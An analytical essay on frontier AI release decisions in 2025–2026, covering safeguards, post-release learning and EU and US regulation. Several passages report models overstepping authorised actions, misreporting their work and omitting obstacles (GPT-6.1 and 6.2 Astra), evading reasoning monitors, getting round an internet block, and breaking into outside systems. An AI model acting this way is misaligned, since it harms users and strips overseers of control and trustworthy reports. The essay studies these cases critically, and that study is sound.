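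OpenAI also had to guard against harmful actions by the model itself. It placed decoy targets in the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. With production safeguards switched off, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. Both findings could be right, because a model can behave safely in one test and harmfully in another. The case for release therefore depends heavily on which tests OpenAI chose to count.

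On launch day, OpenAI also reported in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble. Astra could also sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released it anyway, reasoning that it was better aligned overall and that the evidence of evasion came mainly from tests that had asked for evasion.

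The safeguards did more to shape the release than to block it. Ordinary users received a version that refuses advanced hacking work, and OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow. In November OpenAI gave selected, approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained for security work. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the model also found flaws in OpenAI's own systems, which the company then patched. In that case selective access produced a safety benefit without OpenAI giving everyone the dangerous capability.

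### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report its actions accurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but it was hard to combine this persistence with staying within limits.

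This is the clearest case of a missing safeguard stopping a release. The obstacle was the model's conduct, which OpenAI's staff had measured against an internal standard and did not present as a new danger rating. That conduct was also a commercial problem, because a company that buys an assistant to work unsupervised does not want one that exceeds its instructions and misreports the result. OpenAI may therefore have had good business reasons to wait, so the episode is weaker evidence of what it would do with a model that was dangerous to outsiders but excellent for customers.

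Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well, but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that the company would not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, and that most of the year's incidents had come from internal evaluations.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) placed the launch in a "heated battle" with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which was days from its stock-market debut. Outside testing led to a repair before the release. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received early versions on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the outer classifiers switched off, one early version rarely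 refused requests to help evade the checks that companies make on orders for genetic material. OpenAI then sent a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

OpenAI's system card, which reports a model's test results, was less reassuring about the kind of fault that had held back GPT-6.1. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's admission in the card that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. On most other alignment evaluations, it was roughly level with GPT-6 Astra. The new model may well be a great improvement on the shelved GPT-6.1, but OpenAI published a comparison with GPT-6 Astra instead, so outsiders cannot tell how much it improved or whether OpenAI also changed its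 standard for release.

### The price of the safeguards

Safeguards use computing power and time that OpenAI would like to spend on its next model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, which is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. At that rate, the same machines can do about a sixth less work, though the overhead varies widely between tasks. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from moving its experiments into more secure environments. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said researchers could not proceed until their work met the new requirements (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

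OpenAI paused again on 20 September, when a model in training got round a block on internet access. It stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but give it more confidence to proceed. It now asks for a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. This supports the premise that releases wait on safeguards, because when a rule slows releases, a developer has reason to want anything that satisfies the rule more quickly. Cheaper monitoring, or an alignment method that worked at the first attempt, would let OpenAI run more experiments and release sooner. Some of the benefit of better safety research would then go toward faster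 development, as the critics of RLHF fear.

### How firmly the gate holds

OpenAI's actions are stronger evidence than its announcements. A company that wants to look responsible can easily say that safety slows it down, but it loses more when it misses a planned launch, leaves a large training run idle and halts work for 11 days while rivals continue. The Astra delays and the shelving of GPT-6.1 make it reasonable to believe that, at least since July 2026, OpenAI has sometimes waited for safeguards it did not yet have.

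The rules were much less firm than they had looked on paper. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still only planning the update, and on 1 September it announced that it had rated a model Critical and was satisfied with the safeguards, without announcing a new version of the framework. Within a few weeks it had described the protections it thought such a model needed, built them and judged them adequate. One can defend this, since nobody could have written detailed rules for a model that did not exist. But OpenAI set the standard when it already had a product that needed to meet it, which is when the temptation to set it low is greatest.

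Anthropic weakened its policy more openly when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that a developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful. Yet a pledge that lapses whenever rivals are close gives little protection in a close race. Anthropic has still been cautious in practice, holding models back and offering Claude Mythos only to approved organisations.

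If a developer releases its models whenever a competitor is close, with or without safeguards, a safeguard doesn't enable release and only its direct benefit counts. The full argument applies best to a developer with a comfortable lead and strict safety requirements for release.

Even at OpenAI, the recent delays have lasted only weeks. If a better safeguard had let GPT-6.1 Astra go out on 1 October, the public would have had it about a month and a half before GPT-6.2. Using the invented numbers from the earlier calculation and assuming little acceleration, the learning from that extra time would lower the risk of a later catastrophe by about 0.15 percentage points, and the lost preparation would raise it by 0.03. If the earlier release again added 0.1 points of direct harm, the net gain would be only 0.02 points, compared with 0.38 for a six-month delay. With a gap this short, the net gain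 depends mostly on how much damage the model would have done in those seven weeks.

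## What has release taught that testing before release had not?

A lesson from release supports iterative deployment only if the developer could not have learned it without the release. Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and a few outside researchers have published enough detail about particular cases to judge roughly how much developers have learned only through release.

### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. By 27 April, early use and complaints had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

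OpenAI had tested the update before launch, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The results of its automated tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions, seemed to like it. None of the tests that could delay a launch measured flattery, although some of the company's researchers were studying related problems. A few experienced staff who had chatted with the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

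OpenAI had a warning before the release but discounted it, and wide use then produced evidence too strong to dismiss. The A/B test would have failed even with more users, because people often enjoy flattery, and a test of whether they like the answers will tend to favour flattering ones.

Training on user feedback also helped cause the fault. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. User feedback can therefore make a model worse if the developer trains on it carelessly.

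OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but the company did not say how many of them used the faulty version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a case in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for encouragement and received it.

Restoring the old version removed the immediate problem. OpenAI also promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, to add tests for flattery and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. But it published no measure of flattery before and after, so outsiders could not tell whether the new process would catch a similar fault. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", and Willison (2025) welcomed the longer one, likening it to a good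 engineering report after an outage.

### Users in distress

OpenAI also admitted after the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. In September it announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and introduce parental controls. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people showed signs of distress and how much the model's answers had improved.

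| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in poor responses in real use | Fall in poor responses, judged by clinicians | Automated test score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

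The figures for real use and the automated tests compare the updated GPT-5 with the August version, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations. The Cyberbullying Research Center calculated that, with at least 800 million weekly users, the top two percentages amount to about 560,000 and more than 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI's experience with distressed users is probably the best evidence for learning from release. The company could hardly have learned from laboratory tests how many people would turn to a chatbot in a crisis. It checked its changes in three ways, and it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models.

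The measurements have limits. OpenAI wrote the definition of a poor response and did the counting itself. Clinicians rating the same answer agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Signs this rare are hard to count, for the same reason that misuse classifiers raise so many false alarms, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially. It reported that poor responses in real use fell by 65% but did not give the starting rate, so readers can't work out how many fewer conversations that was. Better answers may not lead to better outcomes, and OpenAI did not measure whether fewer people came to harm.

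A follow-up in May 2026 addressed danger that builds up gradually, so that no single message looks alarming. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes that carry earlier warning signs into later conversations. When the signs were spread over separate chats, safe responses rose by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within one long chat, the increases were 50% and 16%, respectively. The evidence for this second repair is weaker than for the October one because all these figures come from internal tests that imitate dangerous situations, and OpenAI gave none from real use.

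OpenAI published these estimates almost three years after it launched ChatGPT. The conversations had been available to study for much of that time, but a developer learns from release only what it decides to look for.

### What attackers did with the models

Before release, a developer can test whether a model will help write malicious software, but the developer cannot easily find out who will ask for that help or what they will do with it. OpenAI and Anthropic learn this after release by investigating suspicious accounts. They ban the accounts and publish some of the cases.

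After two years of such reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) concluded that attackers usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that some use several AI models at different stages. If so, a refusal by one model interrupts only part of an operation. This helps explain why OpenAI's investigators focus on patterns of behaviour instead of single exchanges (OpenAI, 2025).

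Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity into a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Every observation fitted a category, but the catalogue had no entry for the behaviours that distinguished the most dangerous accounts. Laboratory tests built around the same catalogue would probably have missed those behaviours. Anthropic says it updated its classifiers as a result.

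Its next study, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found that attackers had moved from asking AI for advice to having it carry out much of an operation, and that individuals now ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One operator, whom Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa, exposing people who had no say in whether Anthropic should release Claude.

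Anthropic says that in each case it stopped the activity and strengthened its safeguards, but it does not say how much more misuse the stronger safeguards now prevent. Its cases also don't show how common misuse is, because it chose the most notable ones and says they are not typical.

Counting this as a benefit of release is also somewhat circular, because part of what Anthropic learned concerns harm that access to Claude made possible. The attackers might have used another company's model instead, so the extra harm could be anywhere from very little to most of the damage. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI changed an attack's speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI.

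A developer can at least watch how people use a hosted model. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI described two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that produced social media posts about data centres, electricity bills and American tariffs. The posts attracted little or no attention, but some of the operators asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which showed OpenAI how they hoped to avoid detection by the social networks. The developer of an open-weight model would not have seen any of this if the same people had run the model on their own computers.

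### A long-running model and its first users

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports on an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. The company's existing tests, which suited models that work for shorter periods, missed the model's tendency to keep pursuing a goal after meeting a restriction, sometimes by taking steps the user had not allowed. OpenAI saw this during limited, monitored use by its own staff, and paused their access.

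OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to keep its instructions in mind during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole task, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result the user would not approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion.

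That is a real before-and-after test, but a modest one. OpenAI gave no counts, and the model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay. The situations also came from failures the company already knew about, so the replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure.

The blogger thezvi was glad that OpenAI had paused the model but thought it a bad sign that a pause counted as good news. He thinks iterative deployment can work if developers use incidents to find the underlying problem, but that patching each incident separately leaves a "time bomb". OpenAI did some of both. Better memory for instructions addresses one likely cause, while the monitor catches bad results whatever their cause. Whether these fixes carry over to stronger models is a separate question.

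Few people outside the company were at risk, though keeping the model internal did not fully contain it. In one evaluation, it published results that it should have shared only with staff. OpenAI soon withdrew them, but participants in a public benchmark contest had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The leak did no obvious damage in this case.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

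Outside researchers can study a model only if the developer gives them access, and some of their questions take months to answer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, examined the fear that chatbots will help untrained people make dangerous viruses. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

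Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

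Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but it is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for these models and novices.

The models had beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge, so the trial suggests that such tests can overstate how much the models would help a novice in practice. Findings like this can justify a release, or at least calm exaggerated fears, but they take a long time to produce. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 during the trial and had since released GPT-5.1. Hong and colleagues caution against treating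 their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

The trial also needed much less than a public release, since only 77 people used the models. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the result does not show how well the public safeguards worked. A developer could in principle arrange such a trial before launch, but it would then have to wait most of a year for the result.

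### How much of the learning needed wide release?

OpenAI wrote that the July 2026 case reinforced the value of iterative deployment, but every observation in it came from internal deployment. The case supports careful, gradual use by a small group, and it counts somewhat against the claim that a developer must release publicly to learn.

OpenAI's employees, however, probably use a model mostly for demanding technical work, and their use would not have revealed much about people in a mental health crisis. A developer needs outside users to learn about that, but perhaps not hundreds of millions of them. At the rates that OpenAI reported, a trial with 100,000 ordinary users would include about 70 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 150 with explicit signs of suicidal planning. That should be enough to find many of the model's poor answers and roughly estimate how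 often they occur. The trial would have to run for several months to observe emotional attachment, which grows with use, and volunteers might differ from the wider public.

Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Wide release produces ten million conversations quickly, but someone still has to recognise the fault. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using OpenAI's reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's rules for model behaviour. The method also found differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had already complained about, which is a good check on its accuracy.

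OpenAI has since found a partial substitute for release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, deleted its last answer and had the new model write another. They counted the bad answers to forecast how often the new model would give them after release. Models also have more trouble recognizing these simulated conversations as tests than they do conventional evaluations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of those in some conventional evaluations.

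OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. The simulation would also have exposed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before launch, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

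But for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of that same fault per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

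The simulation depends on conversations from earlier releases, so it supports having made those releases. It also weakens the case for releasing the next model early to learn from it, because the developer can now learn some of the same things beforehand. Outsiders can run a version of the simulation too, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) did in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* with WildChat, a public collection of chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

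Determined attackers remain the hardest group to imitate in testing, because they invent methods and change them when a developer blocks their accounts. But a developer could probably have learned much of what wide release taught about common faults from staff, a limited trial or old conversations. In the earlier calculation, the learning that only release provides would then be well below the total, so less acceleration would be enough to defeat the argument.

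### Who pays for the lessons, and who reports them

The developer gains most directly from what it learns after release, while users and strangers bear much of the harm. Someone who received a harmful answer in early 2025 gained nothing from the better model that October. The Decoder reported on lawsuits over suicides, including those of minors, that the plaintiffs connect with chatbots and that predate OpenAI's October changes. These are allegations, and a court may find other causes. They still show why it is too simple to call early mistakes minor, since a mistake that matters little to the world may do great harm to one family.

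A developer can spread the risks of release more fairly by starting with informed volunteers, as OpenAI proposed after the GPT-4o update. But volunteers can consent only for themselves, not for the hotel guests, patients or government employees whose data an attacker steals with a model's help.

Developers also write most of the accounts of what they learned, and they can describe only the failures they found. They can present a contained failure as proof that their approach works, but they have little incentive to publish one they still cannot fix. OpenAI's June 2026 misuse report concerned campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself, subjects in which it has a commercial interest. Since user conversations are private, outsiders can rarely check how companies chose their cases. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky of Common Sense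 Media, an American children's advocacy group, welcomed separate protections for teenagers but asked OpenAI for evidence that they work.

Still, OpenAI has published some unflattering information, including its decision to overrule its own testers in 2025 and the forecast that was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues finalized their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures, although they had changed their method after the model's release. If developers finalized their predictions in this way for every model and published the failures along with the successes, outsiders could begin to estimate how much developers learn from a month of release.

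## Have governments and the public used the time to adapt?

OpenAI also argues that gradual release gives everyone else time to prepare. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) call this aim "AI resilience", meaning the organisations, systems and individuals that help society anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption caused by AI. They compare it with the seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests that made cars safe enough for general use. The comparison is somewhat worrying, because Americans had been driving for about sixty years before federal rules required seat belts in new cars in 1968.

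Adaptation could mean that people know what AI can do, that governments enforce rules on it, or that someone has built defences that would stop an attack or limit the damage. Awareness may not lead to rules, and rules may not get vulnerable computers fixed.

### The EU's rules before and after ChatGPT

The European Union's AI Act is a good test, because its drafting began before ChatGPT's release and ended after it. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, with rules that depended on how an AI system was used. For example, a system that screened job applicants would face strict duties, but a spam filter would not. This approach fit general-purpose AI (GPAI) poorly, since one model can have thousands of uses. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for ten months, but the proposal had no rules for such models. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive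 Regulation Matters*, recalls that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation that August.

The first response was a proposal to exempt general-purpose systems. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes a draft from Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where member governments are represented. Under the draft, putting a general-purpose system on the market would not in itself trigger any duties. The draft listed image recognition, translation and similar functions as examples of what such systems do.

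After France took over the chair, it reversed this in May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes a new draft that set requirements for general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes. Providers of these systems would also have to help the companies that built on them.

On 18 November 2022, 12 days before ChatGPT's launch, representatives of the EU's governments unanimously agreed on the text of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which ministers adopted in December. It would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, but it left most of the details of those rules to a later act, which was to follow a consultation and an impact assessment.

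ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The Express Tribune reported that its popularity led Thierry Breton, the EU's industry chief, and others to call for regulation of similar services. In June, the European Parliament adopted a position that put requirements for foundation models, the large models such products are built on, directly in the draft law. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls it the first draft to take full account of the new systems.

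The governments and Parliament still had to reconcile their texts. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note from November, proposed extra duties for models that posed a "systemic risk". It would have presumed that a model had the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Negotiators settled the main points on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The final law set the threshold at 10^25, so it covers more models.

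| Treatment of general-purpose AI | Draft | Before or after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No specific rules | April 2021 | Before |
| Exemption from duties | November 2021 | Before |
| Some duties, including help for companies that build on the system | May 2022 | Before |
| Some high-risk requirements, with details left to a later act | November 2022 | Before |
| Duties on underlying models, written directly into the law | June 2023 | After |
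| Extra duties for models with systemic risk | November 2023 | After |

Uuk uses this history to argue that ChatGPT did not blindside the negotiators. He contributed to the provisions and has a stake in their reputation, but the drafts support him on the dates. Gstrein and colleagues say that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators. That is also plausible, because legislators could have known about the gap without expecting 100 million people to use a product that fell into it.

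This is probably the best evidence for OpenAI's adaptation argument. Without ChatGPT, the EU might well have passed a law that mentioned general-purpose AI but left the duties attached to it for later. But ChatGPT's sudden success had this effect, while OpenAI's earlier, quieter sale of GPT-3 to programmers apparently did not. Legislators responded to a product their voters were using, which is some reason to doubt that a series of small steps would hold their attention.

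### From agreement to enforcement

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft, sets out one way to comply. The Commission can update the code without reopening the law, which is sensible because the technology changes quickly.

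For a year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's incidents, in which their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over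 AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

The EU AI Act may not cover these incidents. *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an article on the German technology site Hardwareluxx, explains that the act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some specialists think it does not apply. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model escaped its test and affected the EU market. Legislators wrote the rules with released products in mind, but the most alarming events of 2026 came from models that were still being tested.

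The original core of the EU's AI Act, its duties on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, has moved more slowly. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, more than a year after it begins enforcing the act's rules on models.

### The United States

Four years after ChatGPT's launch, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand. Democrats will control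 Congress from January, but a Republican president can veto their bills.

Much of the federal effort has gone into limiting state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funds.

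CCIA, a technology trade group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Few of them concern the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

Elsewhere, states have retreated. More time does not always produce stronger rules, because opponents can use it too. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one based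 on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

OpenAI is one of the companies trying to influence the result. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it argued that almost all uses of the AI of that time should face minimal additional regulation. By June 2026 OpenAI (2026) supported the California and New York laws as steps towards a federal one. It wanted a federal body to test the most capable models and a federal law that would then override state laws on the same risks. That position is defensible, and the law would bind OpenAI as well as its rivals. But OpenAI defends release as a way to give governments time to write rules, and it is also working to limit some of those rules.

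The 2025 post also weakens the adaptation argument. OpenAI described two possibilities. AI might spread like earlier technologies, so that ordinary policy can cope, or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might arrive and spread faster than anything before it. In the second case, OpenAI wrote, one should not expect "typical regulation" to do much, and developers would probably have to work closely with several governments. Gradual release therefore helps lawmakers most in the first case, which is the less dangerous one.

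### How the two speeds compare

About 44 months passed between ChatGPT's launch and the start of EU enforcement. Negotiators reached their deal in the first 12 months. The other 32 went to formal adoption, drafting the code, and the time the law gave companies to prepare.

The research nonprofit METR provides the best-known measure of AI progress over the same years. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which that chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

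On METR's current set of tasks, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. That is about 270 times as long, so the horizon doubled roughly every four and a half months. At that rate, it would have grown more than sixfold during the year in which the EU's duties applied without enforcement.

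The upper figure is uncertain, because METR has too few long tasks to measure such models well and considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. In March 2026, METR also corrected its method, which cut recent models' values by up to 20%. At the rate above, that equals about six weeks of progress, so it barely affects the comparison with a 44-month process.

The measure's implications for regulation are less clear. A model that succeeds half the time on well-defined tasks may be unreliable in ordinary work, and a horizon 270 times as long does not make a model 270 times as dangerous. A well-written rule also need not go out of date each time the horizon doubles. For example, a duty to report serious incidents would make as much sense for GPT-4 as for Mythos. But when a government has to see a capability before agreeing on a response, and then has to give companies time to comply, the models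 it regulates will usually be much stronger than the ones it had in mind.

### Defences and the adaptation buffer

Defenders can move faster than legislators if someone warns them. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Toner argues that trying to stop a capability from spreading will usually fail because the cost of matching it falls quickly, but that society can use the delay to prepare.

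In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues describe what that preparation might involve. Even without controlling who has the model, society can make a harmful use less likely, stop it from causing harm when it happens, or reduce the damage afterwards. For example, police might deter someone from using AI to attack a hospital, the hospital's staff might fix the vulnerable software, and good backups might let the hospital reopen in a day instead of a month.

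The clearest attempt to use such a buffer came in cybersecurity in 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to approved users and OpenAI did the same with Astra's advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that a limited set of organisations would get Astra first, with paying users to follow "in the coming days". That is too little time for much preparation, so the useful buffer is the continuing restriction on the hacking abilities, which lasts until someone steals or unlocks them or another developer offers something similar.

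The results so far are encouraging but limited. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in the Firefox browser, which gives defenders a chance to repair them before attackers find them. However, that count doesn't show how many were fixed, and a repair protects only the people who install it. Nobody knows how many similar flaws remain. Many hospitals and small businesses also can't match Firefox's engineering staff and automatic updates.

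Early access also does little about old weaknesses. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had reached other organisations' systems. According to Hardwareluxx, the models got in through weak passwords and services that required no password. People have known how to fix both for decades, so these organisations did not lack time or a better model. A longer buffer would help them only if it came with money, staff or a legal duty to act.

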